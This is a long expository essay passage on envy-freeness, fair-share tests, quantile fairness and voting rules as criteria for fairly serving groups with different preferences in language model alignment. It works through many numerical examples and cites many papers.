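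The envy test is also hard to satisfy because, as Fleurbaey explains, it combines two principles that conflict. People with the same preferences should end up equally well off whatever their circumstances, and people with the same circumstances should get the same money whatever their preferences. Suppose some people think a certain disability takes £10,000 a year to make up for, others think it takes £2,000, and both views exist among people with and without the disability. The first principle requires giving people with the disability an extra £10,000 or £2,000 depending on their view, but the second requires giving them all the same amount.

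Holcombe, in *Absence of envy does not imply fairness*, objects that the test depends only on the outcome, not on what people deserve or how the outcome came about. What people deserve probably matters little in deciding who gets which response. Procedure might matter more, for instance if a developer consulted only A about which responses to offer. B might then envy nobody because none of the responses offered was any good for B.

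### Can avoiding envy be wasteful?

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three indivisible objects. One person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and another at 35, 40 and 25. Every way of handing out all three leaves somebody envious. Giving the first object to the first person and the second to the second person is envy-free, but only if nobody gets the third.

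People sometimes accept this. Hosseini and Khanna gave four language models from 2024 the problems that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people in 2007. In the problems designed to test it, both people and language models discarded an object of low value to avoid envy. However, equal payoffs often predict what people consider fair better than the absence of envy does. The two can conflict. In the example, giving the third object to the first person and the first object to the second gives both a payoff of 35, but the first person would prefer the other's object, which is worth 45 to them. Doubling the second person's valuations would make the payoffs unequal without changing who envies whom.

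Varian answered the objection about waste by also requiring efficiency. For the original three responses, only serving x to A and y to B meets both requirements. When no allocation meets both, as with q, the developer has to give one up. Withholding q from both groups avoids envy, but it denies A a benefit that would not make B worse off. This seems hard to defend if the only aim is to serve the groups well, though a developer might still worry about always giving the better response to the same group.

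### Choosing among allocations that pass or fail

The envy test sorts allocations into those that pass and those that fail. It doesn't rank the allocations within either category, so it doesn't show which of the two envy-free divisions of fruit is better, or which option is least bad when every efficient allocation fails.

The simplest refinement is to count cases of envy, as Allan Feldman and Alan Kirman proposed in 1974. The count passes the invariance test because rescaling a group's scores never changes whether it envies another group. But Hobara (2021), in *Trial to count the discounted envy*, objects that the count gives the richest person's envy the same weight as anyone else's.

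Feldman and Kirman also considered adding up the score gaps behind the envy, but the total depends on the units of each group's scores. If A receives z and B receives x, the gaps are 1 for A and 0.8 for B, for a total of 1.8. If A receives y and B receives z, the gaps are 2 and 0.2, for a total of 2.2, so the first allocation has less envy. Multiplying B's scores by five changes the totals to 5 and 3, and the second allocation then has less.

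In 1976, Varian suggested using envy to identify who is worst off. His suggestion relies on a result that he and Feldman and Kirman had published two years earlier: if people can swap outcomes freely, then at every efficient allocation someone envies nobody and someone is envied by nobody. If everybody envied somebody, we could start with any person, move to someone they envy, and continue until we reached the same person twice. The people in this loop could all get an outcome they prefer by passing outcomes around it, so the allocation wouldn't be efficient. If everybody were envied by somebody, moving from each person to someone who envies them would produce the same kind of loop.

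Varian treated a person whom nobody envies as worst off, and proposed reducing the number of people whom that person envies, to zero if possible. This is a version of maximin that doesn't require comparing score levels. But it can be unstable. If A receives q and B receives y, nobody envies B, so B counts as worst off. Giving q to B and x to A then makes A worst off. Thomson adds that envy doesn't generally rank people consistently from best to worst off, because one person may not envy a second, and the second may not envy a third, while the first does envy the third.

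Fleurbaey finds that counting cases of envy leaves out too much. Suppose that in one group of four, three people envy the fourth. In another, each person envies the next in a circle, and they can't swap because the envy concerns personal circumstances. The first group has fewer cases of envy, but the second is more symmetrical, and Fleurbaey thinks it is probably preferable. He favours measuring envy by the amount of a transferable resource, such as money, that would remove it.

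In 1978, Pazner and Schmeidler proposed a different standard, egalitarian equivalence. An allocation meets it if there is one reference bundle that each person finds exactly as good as their own share. When the first person has all the apples and the second has all the pears, each would be just as happy with eight of each fruit, so this allocation qualifies. If the first person also gets three of the pears, they find their share as good as nine of each fruit, while the second person finds theirs only as good as six of each.

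These equivalents allow a finer ranking. For example, we could prefer the first division because its lower equivalent is eight of each fruit instead of six. Rescaling either person's scores doesn't change the ranking, because each person compares bundles only by their own scores. But somebody has to choose the mix of apples and pears in the reference bundles, here equal numbers of each, and a different mix could change the ranking. Thomson notes that an efficient allocation can meet this standard even when one person receives everything.

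## Applying the envy test to language models

Under a shared policy, no group can envy another. In *Fair Public Decision Making*, Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) illustrate this with a couple, Alice and Bob, who like different food but must pick one restaurant. If they pick Bob's favourite, Alice may be unhappy, but she would gain nothing by changing places with Bob because they are both eating at the same restaurant. A developer may still have good reasons to give everyone the same policy. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) mentions cases where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than catering to individual preferences.

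### Where envy between groups can come from

If each group has its own policy, giving each group its favourite response rules out envy. This holds even if the developer restricts every group's policy in the same way, for example by keeping it within a fixed KL distance of the reference policy. Each group then gets the allowed policy that is best by its own scores. Any other group's policy is also allowed, so it can't score higher. A restriction causes envy only if it differs between groups, or if serving one group leaves less for another.

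Scarce computing power is one such case, as with the response q that the developer could provide to only one group. Rationing can also make the test depend on the zero point of a group's scores. Suppose A's members get three responses a day, each as good as z, and B's members get five, each as good as y. A's scores are 2 for z and 0 for y, so A's ration totals 6 and B's totals 0, and A doesn't envy B. If we add 10 to all of A's scores, the totals become 36 and 50, and A does envy B. Adding up scores assumes that a response scored 0 is as good as no response, and choices between responses can't establish that.

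Dang, Halpern and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences*, where they use Bradley-Terry estimates to divide indivisible items. In their method, people take turns picking the remaining item with the highest estimated value, so everyone ends up with nearly the same number of items and the unknown constant has little effect. A developer could likewise give every group the same number of responses, or ask people to compare whole rations.

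A group can also envy another because the developer has little data about it. If A is small, its reward model may be so inaccurate that B's policy would serve A's members better than their own does. A's reward model is unlikely to show this, since the developer trained A's policy to score highly on that same model. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) has a similar result for prediction. If each group's model has the lowest error of all the available models on that group's sample, then no group envies another on that sample. This may not hold for new people, but the paper gives conditions under which it does with high probability. So a developer should test for envy with comparisons not used in training.

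Limits on behaviour can differ between groups without anyone intending it. Suppose a safety filter wrongly refuses 10% of harmless medical questions from A's members and 2% from B's, perhaps because A's members phrase them differently. Everyone wants an answer, so A's members would rather the filter treated them as members of B. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, call a classification algorithm envy-free if nobody who is about to be classified would rather belong to another group. They prove that an envy-free algorithm for yes-or-no decisions must have the same error rates for every group if preferences don't depend on group membership. The developer can check whether the error rates match without using any reward scores.

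### Envy-free classification

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) traces the envy test in machine learning to Zafar and colleagues (2017). They gave each group its own classifier and required that no group get the desirable outcome more often under another group's classifier.

A year later, Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues applied the test to individuals and to more than two outcomes. In their example, a company decides which credit card to offer each person. Bob may get a card with higher fees than Alice's, but he doesn't envy her if he prefers his card's rewards programme. The company earns different amounts from different offers, and tries to lose as little as possible while leaving nobody envious.

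The envy test constrains a developer that aims to minimize cost only if the cost of a response depends on who receives it. If each response costs the same regardless of who receives it, the cheapest policy is to give everyone the cheapest response, which passes the test. The envy test therefore can't prevent a developer from serving all groups badly.

Most of the paper by Balcan and colleagues is about whether a rule that leaves nobody envious in a sample will also avoid envy among other people. One approach gives each new person whatever the most similar person in the sample got, but this can require a sample that grows exponentially with the number of characteristics used to describe people. Balcan and colleagues prove that no other way of extending an arbitrary assignment avoids this problem. If the rule instead mixes classifiers from a fairly simple family, the required sample grows only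 almost in proportion to a measure of the family's complexity. However, these guarantees are for approximate envy-freeness, which, unlike exact envy-freeness, can depend on the units.

### How a tolerance depends on units

In practice a developer has to allow some tolerance, because scores are only estimates and a tiny error can turn a tie into envy. The definition that Balcan and colleagues use has two tolerances. Write $u_i(p)$ for person $i$'s average utility from lottery $p$, and let $p_i$ be the lottery that $i$ receives. For two people $i$ and $j$ drawn at random, they require

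$$\Pr\big(u_i(p_i) < u_i(p_j) - \theta\big) \le \phi.$$

The tolerance φ is a share of pairs of people, so it has no unit. The tolerance θ is an amount of utility, and the assumption that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 gives it a meaning. Dang and colleagues make the same assumption in their end-to-end method. They also use the same logistic curve for everybody, which amounts to assuming that everyone chooses equally consistently. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (2021) extends the envy test to groups and allows each group to prefer another group's recommendations by up to a fixed amount of utility.

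Suppose A receives y and B receives z, so that A's envy is 2 points and B's is 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.4, only A's envy counts. If we multiply B's scores by five, B's envy rises to 1 point and counts too, so this approximate version fails the invariance test that the exact version passes.

Unlike a tolerance on raw scores, a tolerance stated as a share of comparisons keeps its meaning when someone rescales the scores. For example, the developer could require that A's members choose B's response over their own no more than 60% of the time. For single responses, this is the same as a tolerance of 0.4 on the raw Bradley-Terry scores, since a gap of 0.4 gives a choice probability of about 60%.

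A tolerance stated as a share still depends on how consistently a group's members choose. Members who choose erratically will split almost evenly between any two responses, so they could lose a lot of utility without the share exceeding 60%. A developer could instead set the tolerance at a fraction, such as a tenth, of the gap between a group's best and worst responses. That passes the invariance test, but it depends on which responses are on the list.

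### Expected scores and win rates can disagree

When policies are lotteries over responses, we can measure whether a group prefers another group's policy in two ways, which can give opposite answers. We can compare the group's average score for each policy, or we can repeatedly draw a response from each policy, have the group's members choose between them, and count how often each policy wins.

Suppose A receives a response that it scores at 0, and B receives a lottery that A scores at +2 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. On A's scores, B's lottery averages

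$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times (-6) = -0.4,$$

so A doesn't envy B. But in comparisons made by A's members, B's lottery wins

$$0.7\,\sigma(2) + 0.3\,\sigma(-6) \approx 0.7 \times 0.881 + 0.3 \times 0.002 \approx 0.62,$$

or 62% of the time. We can call this majority envy: A's members choose a response from B's policy over one from their own more than half the time.

The measures differ because a comparison counts only as a win or a loss, whatever the gap in scores. The response at −6 is terrible for A, but it loses barely more comparisons than one at −4 would. Expected scores count the full −6, which assumes that the gaps between A's scores reflect how A would rank lotteries.

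Rescaling doesn't change either result, as long as the logistic curve is adjusted to fit the same choices. But a real difference in choice consistency can change the win rate. If A's members had the same utilities but were only a quarter as consistent, their scores would shrink to 0.5 and −1.5, and B's lottery would win 49% of comparisons instead of 62%. If A's members never made mistakes, B's lottery would win 70%. The expected score stays negative at any finite consistency, because consistency multiplies both scores equally.

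Which measure is better seems to depend on the purpose. Win rates come directly from observed choices and need no assumption about lotteries, so they are easier to audit. But if some responses could do serious harm, a majority of wins is poor evidence that a group would be better off with the other policy.

### A guarantee for every group at once

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a guarantee based on win rates for one prompt with a fixed list of candidate responses. Each user belongs to one or more known groups and makes one comparison. The developer may serve different lotteries to different users, but every lottery must stay within the same KL distance of a reference policy.

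For a group $g$, write $M_g(\ell, \pi)$ for the majority margin of a lottery $\ell$ over the policy π, when $g$'s members compare a response drawn from $\ell$ with one drawn from what π gives them. The policy's exploitability for the group is the margin of the strongest allowed challenger:

$$\mathrm{Expl}_g(\pi) = \max_{\ell}\, M_g(\ell, \pi).$$

An exploitability of zero means that no single allowed lottery would win a majority of the group's comparisons against what its members now get. The paper proves that its algorithm keeps exploitability below a small error $e_g$ for all groups at once, with high probability. The proof needs no Bradley-Terry model or any other theory of how people choose. (The paper also derives bounds on average utility, which do need one, and tests the method on coffee ratings.)

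The guarantee also limits envy between groups that don't overlap, although this isn't one of the paper's theorems. If nobody belongs to both A and B, all of A's members receive one lottery, $\pi_A$, and all of B's receive another, $\pi_B$. Both satisfy the same KL limit, so $\pi_B$ is one of the challengers that the guarantee for A covers. Therefore

$$M_A(\pi_B, \pi_A) \le \mathrm{Expl}_A(\pi) \le e_A.$$

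Since the margin is the share won minus the share lost, B's lottery wins at most $(1 + e_A)/2$ of the comparisons made by A's members, or 55% when the error $e_A$ is 0.1. The same argument applies to B, so neither group has more than slight majority envy. It would fail if B had a looser KL limit or access to extra responses, because B's lottery might then not be an allowed challenger for A.

Low exploitability is a stronger requirement than the absence of envy, and it rules out some wasteful allocations that pass the envy test. For example, serving z to both groups leaves nobody envious, but A's members choose x over z 73% of the time, a margin of 0.46. If x is allowed, the exploitability for A is at least 0.46.

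The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons a group supplies. By the paper's formula, with four responses, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, a group that makes up a fifth of users would need to supply about 190,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1. This is a worst-case bound, and a much smaller number may be enough in practice. Checking for envy of one particular policy also takes far fewer comparisons. A thousand fresh comparisons between A's policy and B's would estimate the win rate to within about three percentage points.

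### How the algorithm works

When groups don't overlap, the developer can solve a separate problem for each. The paper's algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, is for cases where one person belongs to several groups, such as older people and parents, but can receive only one lottery.

The algorithm keeps a lottery and a weight for each group. In each round it does the following:

1. It takes a new user and forms a weighted average of the lotteries of that user's groups.
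2. It asks the user to compare two responses. In the more efficient version, it draws the first from this average and the second at random from the rest.
3. It gives the winner a positive score and the loser a negative one. The winner's score is larger if the current policy often serves the loser, because replacing a response that users rarely get would help little.
4. It shifts the lottery of each of the user's groups towards the winner, then brings it back within the KL limit if necessary.
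5. It raises a group's weight if that group's lottery did better on this comparison than the average did, and lowers it if it did worse.

The final policy averages the policies from all the rounds. Drawing the first response from the current policy makes the number of comparisons needed grow with the number of responses instead of the number of pairs. With six responses, the relevant factor is 5 instead of 15.

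When groups overlap, the guarantee still covers each group's average, but it offers little protection to small subgroups. Older parents, for example, might get a lottery they dislike without much effect on the average for older people or for parents. The developer can add older parents as a separate group. The other groups then need only slightly more data, because the bound depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm, but older parents must supply enough comparisons of their own.

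### Envy hidden inside a group

Even when groups don't overlap, some members of one group may envy another. Suppose 60% of A's members prefer x to y and 40% prefer y to x. If A receives x and B receives y, A as a whole doesn't envy B, but 40% of its members do. Balcan and colleagues object to group notions of fairness because a rule can satisfy them and still be plainly unfair to individuals.

Another problem is that if a group's members receive different policies, the group's average policy may not represent what any of them gets. *Online certification*, which points this out, finds that the group and individual versions of the test nearly agree when members have similar preferences and similar policies, but it leaves the general case open.

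We could instead require that a certain fraction of each group's members be free of envy. *Almost Envy-Freeness in Group Resource Allocation* (2019) considers two groups that divide indivisible goods, with each group's members sharing what their group gets. There is always a division in which at least half of each group's members either don't envy the other group or would stop if one good were removed from its share. No higher fraction can be guaranteed. Giving a language model's response to one group doesn't use it up, so a developer can often do better, but the result shows how weak a guarantee for individuals can be when a whole group has to share one outcome.

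The simplest remedy for envy is probably to let people choose which group's policy they use. If 40% of A's members prefer B's policy, they can switch to it, and any remaining envy would come from not knowing about the alternatives or from rules against switching. Letting people choose doesn't work for limits they shouldn't be able to escape, such as protections for children, or when computing power is scarce.

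### Learning from complaints

A developer might also discover envy by waiting for people to report it. *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (Liu, Kempe and Micha, 2026) studies an algorithm that starts with no information about what people want. Its example is a laboratory that allocates equipment time to research groups each week and hears complaints afterwards. Groups sharing limited computing time at busy hours would be in a similar position.

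In each round, the algorithm proposes an allocation and receives one complaint of envy that removing a single item wouldn't eliminate, if there is any such envy. It keeps track of every set of valuations that fits the complaints so far, because simply giving the complaining group something from the group it envies may lead back to an earlier allocation. It picks one of these sets and proposes an allocation that would be fair if those were the true valuations. A new complaint rules out that set and others too. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, the algorithm finds a fair allocation in a manageable (polynomial) number of rounds, even if an adversary chooses which complaint it receives.

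If a complaint shows only that somebody is envious, the number of rounds the algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the number of participants. A developer should therefore record who complained and whose treatment they would have preferred. These complaints also pass the invariance test, because each one contains only a preference between two bundles.

Liu and colleagues note that the process may stop at an unfair allocation if people who would be dissatisfied don't notice or don't complain. This seems a serious problem for language models, whose users rarely see what other groups receive. Showing people unlabeled responses from both policies and asking them to choose would be more reliable than waiting for complaints.

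### A fair-share test for one shared policy

For a shared policy, Conitzer and colleagues replace envy with proportionality, which means each of $n$ people should get at least $1/n$ of the utility they would get if they could make every decision themselves. This is meaningful when everyone shares the outcome, but it depends on the zero point of each person's scores. In the example, x gives A its maximum score of 3 but gives B 0 out of a possible 1, so x fails. If we add 10 to B's scores, B gets 10 out of a possible 11 from x, and x passes.

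We can remove this dependence by comparing the policy with a lottery instead of with a fraction. Let $f_h$ be group $h$'s favourite response, and suppose the alternative is to pick one of the $n$ groups at random and serve its favourite to everyone. A policy π passes the fair-share test if every group $g$ likes it at least as much as this lottery:

$$\sum_s \pi(s)\, r_g(s) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h} r_g(f_h).$$

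Rescaling $g$'s scores multiplies both sides by $a_g$ and adds $b_g$ to both, so the inequality still holds or fails exactly as before. Here the lottery gives x or y with equal probability:

| | A's score | B's score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over favourites | 1.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| x | 3 | 0 | no, B prefers the lottery |
| z | 2 | 0.8 | yes |
| y | 0 | 1 | no, A prefers the lottery |

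Among single responses, only z passes, whatever unit and zero point each group's scores use. Win rates give the same result. Each group's members choose z over the lottery in 57% of comparisons, but B's members choose x over it in only 38%, and A's choose y over it in only 27%. The result depends on more than each group's ranking of the responses. If B scored z at 0.4 instead of 0.8, B would still rank it second, but z would fail.

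The idea is well established in bargaining theory, where it is closely related to midpoint domination. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) lists midpoint domination among five "classical and uncontroversial" axioms. *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (2019) likewise requires that everyone do at least as well as under a given random procedure, and defends this as a principle of fairness, not a reflection of bargaining power.

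At least one policy always passes the test, because the lottery over favourites does, and often many others pass too. A policy that mixes x and z passes if it serves x no more than 37.5% of the time, and one that mixes y and z passes if it serves y no more than 25% of the time. To choose among the policies that pass, a developer could maximise the product of the groups' gains over the lottery. This again selects z, even when lotteries are allowed. Unlike a reference policy, the lottery baseline isn't biased towards groups whose members wrote more of the training text.

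The developer must still choose each group's share of the lottery, but this weight is explicit. In the example, z passes as long as A's favourite, x, has between 20% and 67% of the lottery. Giving every group an equal share would reward groups for splitting. If A divided into three groups with identical preferences, x would have 75% of the lottery and z would fail. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) distinguish a guarantee for each individual from a stronger one that gives like-minded people influence in proportion to their number. If the lottery draws a person at random instead of a group, it satisfies the stronger guarantee, and splitting a group makes no difference.

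The choice of benchmark matters too. *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* (Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin, 2021) also studies a uniform lottery over all outcomes. For a language model this would be mostly gibberish, so nearly any sensible response would beat it. Favourites are a better benchmark because adding terrible responses doesn't affect them. But the text a reward model scores highest may just exploit the model's errors. A safer benchmark for each group would be the policy produced by training on that group's preferences alone.

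A shared policy also answers many prompts, which makes compromise easier. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that Alice could choose the restaurant and Bob the film afterwards. Suppose a second prompt has two responses, and A prefers one by 1 point while B prefers the other by 4. If the developer serves x on the first prompt and B's favourite on the second, then compared with using the lottery on both, A gains 1.5 on the first and loses 0.5 on the second, while B loses 0.5 and gains 2, so both gain overall. This calculation doesn't compare A's points with B's, but it assumes that a group's points mean the same on both prompts.

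Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, reject the kind of compromise that the fair-share test allows. They argue that when $N$ agents all share the result of each action, each agent should control $1/N$ of the probability and use it only on its favourites. They give the example of two children in a car, one who always sits in the second-best seat and one who alternates between the best and the worst. Only the second child ever gets the front seat. Their rule passes the invariance test, since rescaling can't change a group's favourite. In the example, it requires serving x half the time and y half the time, although both groups would rather have z for certain. Their measure of procedural fairness gives z a score of 0 and x, A's favourite, a score of 0.5, so serving only x counts as fairer than the compromise. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses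 for the sake of an equal voice. That may be reasonable for people who take turns, but it is harder to accept for a reply to someone who is grieving, when both groups prefer z to a coin toss.

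## Rank, veto and majority rules for one shared policy

The fair-share test usually leaves several policies to choose from. Rules from voting theory can pick one, and they need no common unit because they rely only on each group's own preferences. But Kenneth Arrow's theorem limits such rules, so every rule in this section violates at least one of his conditions.

### Why strength of preference is not enough

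Arrow used only rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he saw no use for information about how strong people's preferences are if those strengths can't be compared between people. Amartya Sen's extension of the theorem supports this view by showing that scores for strength of preference don't help without a common scale.

One of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the collective ranking of two responses to depend only on what each group thinks of those two. To rank x against z, a rule may therefore use A's scores of 3 and 2 and B's scores of 0 and 0.8, but nothing about y. Subtracting 2 from A's scores turns them into 1 and 0, and dividing B's scores by 0.8 turns them into 0 and 1. Rescaling can turn any two unequal scores into 1 and 0 in the same order, so a rule that passes the invariance test can use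 only the fact that A prefers x and B prefers z, not the size of either gap.

That isn't enough to rank the responses sensibly. Suppose the rule treats both groups alike and doesn't favour any response by name. Then x and z must tie, because A prefers x and B prefers z. Now add a response z′ that both groups like less than z but B still prefers to x. For the same reason, x ties with z′. A consistent ranking would then have to tie z with z′, although both groups prefer z. This version assumes more than Arrow did, since he required only that nobody be a dictator, but it fails in the same way.

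One option is to give up independence and measure each gap against a third response, y. On A's scores, moving from z to x covers a third of the distance between A's worst and best responses. On B's, moving from x to z covers 80% of the distance. Rescaling can't change these fractions, but they depend on y. A product of gains over the worst response and the fair-share test both give up independence in this way. The encyclopedia uses an example from Marc Fleurbaey to explain that the envy test does too, because it depends on what people think of a swapped allocation that nobody is proposing.

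Another option is to give up a complete and consistent ranking. Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence, but its results can form a cycle. If three groups of equal size rank three responses as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, then two-thirds of people prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a.

### Ranking a policy against all other policies

Alamdari and colleagues give up independence. If there were a short list of policies, we could rank each one by counting how many others a group likes less. There are infinitely many policies, so they measure volume instead of counting:

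1. Treat each policy as a point. With one prompt and three responses, the coordinates are the three probabilities, and all the policies together form a triangle with x, z and y at its corners. In a task with many steps, the coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and the policies form a many-sided solid.
2. Work out each group's average score at every point. Policies that a group likes equally lie on a straight line across the triangle (or a flat slice through the solid).
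3. The policy's rank for that group is the share of the triangle's area on the worse side of the line.

Writing $r_g(\pi)$ for group $g$'s average score under policy π, the rank is

$$F_g(\pi) = \frac{\text{volume of policies } \pi' \text{ with } r_g(\pi') \le r_g(\pi)}{\text{volume of all policies}}.$$

Rescaling a group's scores doesn't move any of its lines, so the ranks pass the invariance test.

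Suppose the developer always serves z. A likes this as much as a lottery that gives x with probability 2/3 and y otherwise, so A's line runs from the z corner to that point on the opposite side. The line divides the triangle's area in the same 2:1 ratio, so A ranks z above 67% of policies. By the same reasoning, B ranks z above 80%. Always serving x ranks at 100% for A and 0% for B, and always serving y ranks at 0% for A and 100% for B.

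A policy is $q$-quantile fair if its rank is at least $q$ for every group. The max-quantile rule picks the policy with the highest $q$, so it is a form of maximin that uses ranks instead of scores. In the example, the chosen policy serves z 94% of the time and x 6% of the time, and both groups rank it above 71% of other policies.

Some policy is always at least $1/e$-quantile fair (about 37%), no matter how many groups there are or how much they disagree. The proof uses the centre of mass of the set of policies. Branko Grünbaum showed in 1960 that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex solid leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. Each group's slice through the centre is such a cut, so every group ranks the central policy above at least $1/e$ of the others. With three responses, the guarantee rises slightly to $(2/3)^2$, or about 44%. The central policy serves x, y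 and z equally often, and group A ranks it above 46% of policies and group B above 45%.

No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose three groups each object to a different response and don't mind which of the other two they get. Every policy serves at least one response a third of the time or more, and the group that objects to that response will rank the policy above at most 44% of others. (The paper's printed example gives each agent a different favourite instead, which proves only a weaker limit.)

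The guarantee matters mostly as a worst case, because the central policy does not depend on anyone's preferences. To find a better policy, the paper's algorithm tries a value of $q$, calculates the average score each group needs for that rank, and checks whether any single policy gives every group at least the score it needs. It then tries a higher or lower value. If several policies share the highest $q$, Alamdari and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the largest total reward. That choice depends on the units of each group's rewards, unless the developer first rescales them all to the same range.

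### Vetoes and approvals

The proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, gives every coalition a right to veto outcomes in proportion to its size. A coalition with 60% of the agents can block a policy if all its members agree that more than 40% of policies are better. The core consists of the policies that no coalition can block. One way to find such a policy is to let the $n$ agents take turns, with each removing the $1/n$ of all policies that it likes least among those remaining. (The formal version allows a small margin, so that something is always left at the end.)

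With two groups, each can block any policy that it ranks below half of all policies. Together they can block any policy if they both prefer some others to it. The veto core therefore excludes serving only x or only y, but includes serving only z. It also includes mixtures of x and z with up to 21% x, and mixtures of z and y with up to 13% y. Unlike a ranking, the veto core gives no way to choose among these policies.

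Alamdari and colleagues also adapt ordinary voting rules. Under approval voting, each agent approves of the policies it ranks above a fixed share of the others, such as 90%, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Under plurality, an agent approves of a policy only if no other policy is better for that agent. The continuous Borda rule adds up the agents' ranks and picks the policy with the highest total. In the example it serves z, with a total of 1.47, compared with 1 for x or y.

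Some of these rules are hard to compute. Plurality requires finding the largest set of agents who can all have their best outcome at once. This can be as hard as finding the largest set of people in a group who have no quarrels with one another, a well-known difficult problem. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee to satisfy more than roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ as many agents as the best policy would, or about a tenth as many when there are 100 agents. Approval voting is NP-hard when approval requires a rank above 7/8, but easy when the required rank is at most $1/e$, because some policy then has everyone's approval. The paper leaves the difficulty of the continuous Borda rule open, but proves that a $q$-quantile fair policy achieves at least a share $q$ of the highest possible Borda total.

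These are worst-case results, and standard optimisation software solved each of the paper's test problems in under ten minutes. Estimating the ranks took longer, up to two hours per problem, because it required scoring 500,000 random policies.

### The warehouse experiment

In the paper's experiment, a policy chooses which of five warehouses to inspect, one at a time. Each warehouse is in a normal state, at risk, or having an incident, and tends to get worse until the policy inspects it. Agents receive a small penalty for each inspection and a large one for incidents at the warehouses they care about.

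The researchers deliberately gave the agents unequal scales. They multiplied each agent's penalties by a random number between 0.25 and the number of agents, so with five agents, one agent's scores could be 20 times as spread out as another's. They tested two cases, one with five agents who each cared about a different warehouse, and one with ten agents who each cared about a random selection. The table gives averages over ten random versions of each. Lower Gini coefficients mean more equal outcomes, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the agents' outcomes:

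| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian (leximin) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 80% approval | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Continuous Borda | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

With five agents, the sum achieved its high total by almost ignoring one of them. Outcomes under the egalitarian rule were somewhat more even but still far from equal. Continuous Borda and max-quantile gave all five agents similar outcomes, although continuous Borda wasn't designed to be egalitarian.

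However, the researchers measured outcomes in a way that favours the rank-based rules. They expressed each agent's result as a fraction of the distance between that agent's worst and best possible results, which gives all agents a common zero and unit. The sum and the egalitarian rule had to use the distorted scales but were judged on the corrected ones. The experiment is good evidence that arbitrary scales can seriously damage the results of both rules. It doesn't show that ranks are fairer than rescaling every agent's scores to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them or maximising the minimum, because the paper didn't test that.

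### Majority rule with lotteries

A response is a Condorcet winner if, compared with each other response in turn, a majority prefers it. When majority preferences form a cycle, there may be no such response, but there is always a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats. This is called a maximal lottery, and Peter Fishburn studied the rule of choosing one in 1984.

Suppose 40% of people rank three responses a, b, c, 35% rank them b, c, a, and 25% rank them c, a, b. The majority margins are 0.3 for a over b, 0.5 for b over c, and 0.2 for c over a. The maximal lottery serves a 50% of the time, b 20% and c 30%. Against a, for example, it gains $0.3 \times 0.2$ from serving c and loses $0.2 \times 0.3$ from serving b, for a margin of zero. Its margins against b and c are also zero, so nothing beats it.

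Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model on this principle. Two policies play a game in which each tries to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, the trained policy has zero exploitability for the whole population, meaning that no other policy can win more than half of the comparisons against it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method implements maximal lotteries when there is no KL penalty.

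Maximal lotteries return probabilities instead of the complete ranking that Arrow required. They need no scores, and they handle preferences that no Bradley-Terry model can fit. They also handle duplicate responses well. An exact copy of response a would tie with a and do equally well against every other response, so the lottery could split a's 50% between the two and leave the other probabilities unchanged.

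But a maximal lottery offers little to minorities. If 51% of people prefer x to y and 49% prefer y to x, it always serves everyone x. Kim and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF without a KL penalty does the same, and that a tiny shift in opinion would switch both methods completely to y.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Developers often don't know which group each annotator belongs to. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, deal with this by treating every recorded comparison as a separate objective. They start with many random candidate reward models and select among them as follows:

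1. Shuffle the comparisons into a random order.
2. Keep only the candidates that predict the first comparison correctly. If none do, keep them all.
3. Do the same with the next comparison, and continue until one candidate remains or the comparisons run out.
4. Repeat with new shuffles to select more candidates, make small random changes to them, and start again.

Multiplying a candidate's scores by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which comparisons it predicts correctly. The paper proves that, if annotators never make mistakes, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal with respect to the comparisons, meaning that no other policy gets all the same comparisons right plus at least one more. The method can therefore look for the groups' policies among the Pareto-optimal ones.

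There may be many other Pareto-optimal policies, however. In the example, A's and B's comparisons disagree on every pair, so each of the six possible rankings of x, z and y agrees with exactly three of the six recorded preferences. All six rankings are therefore Pareto-optimal, including four that match neither group's own ranking. Pareto efficiency alone does not satisfy completeness, because it leaves most pairs of options unranked.

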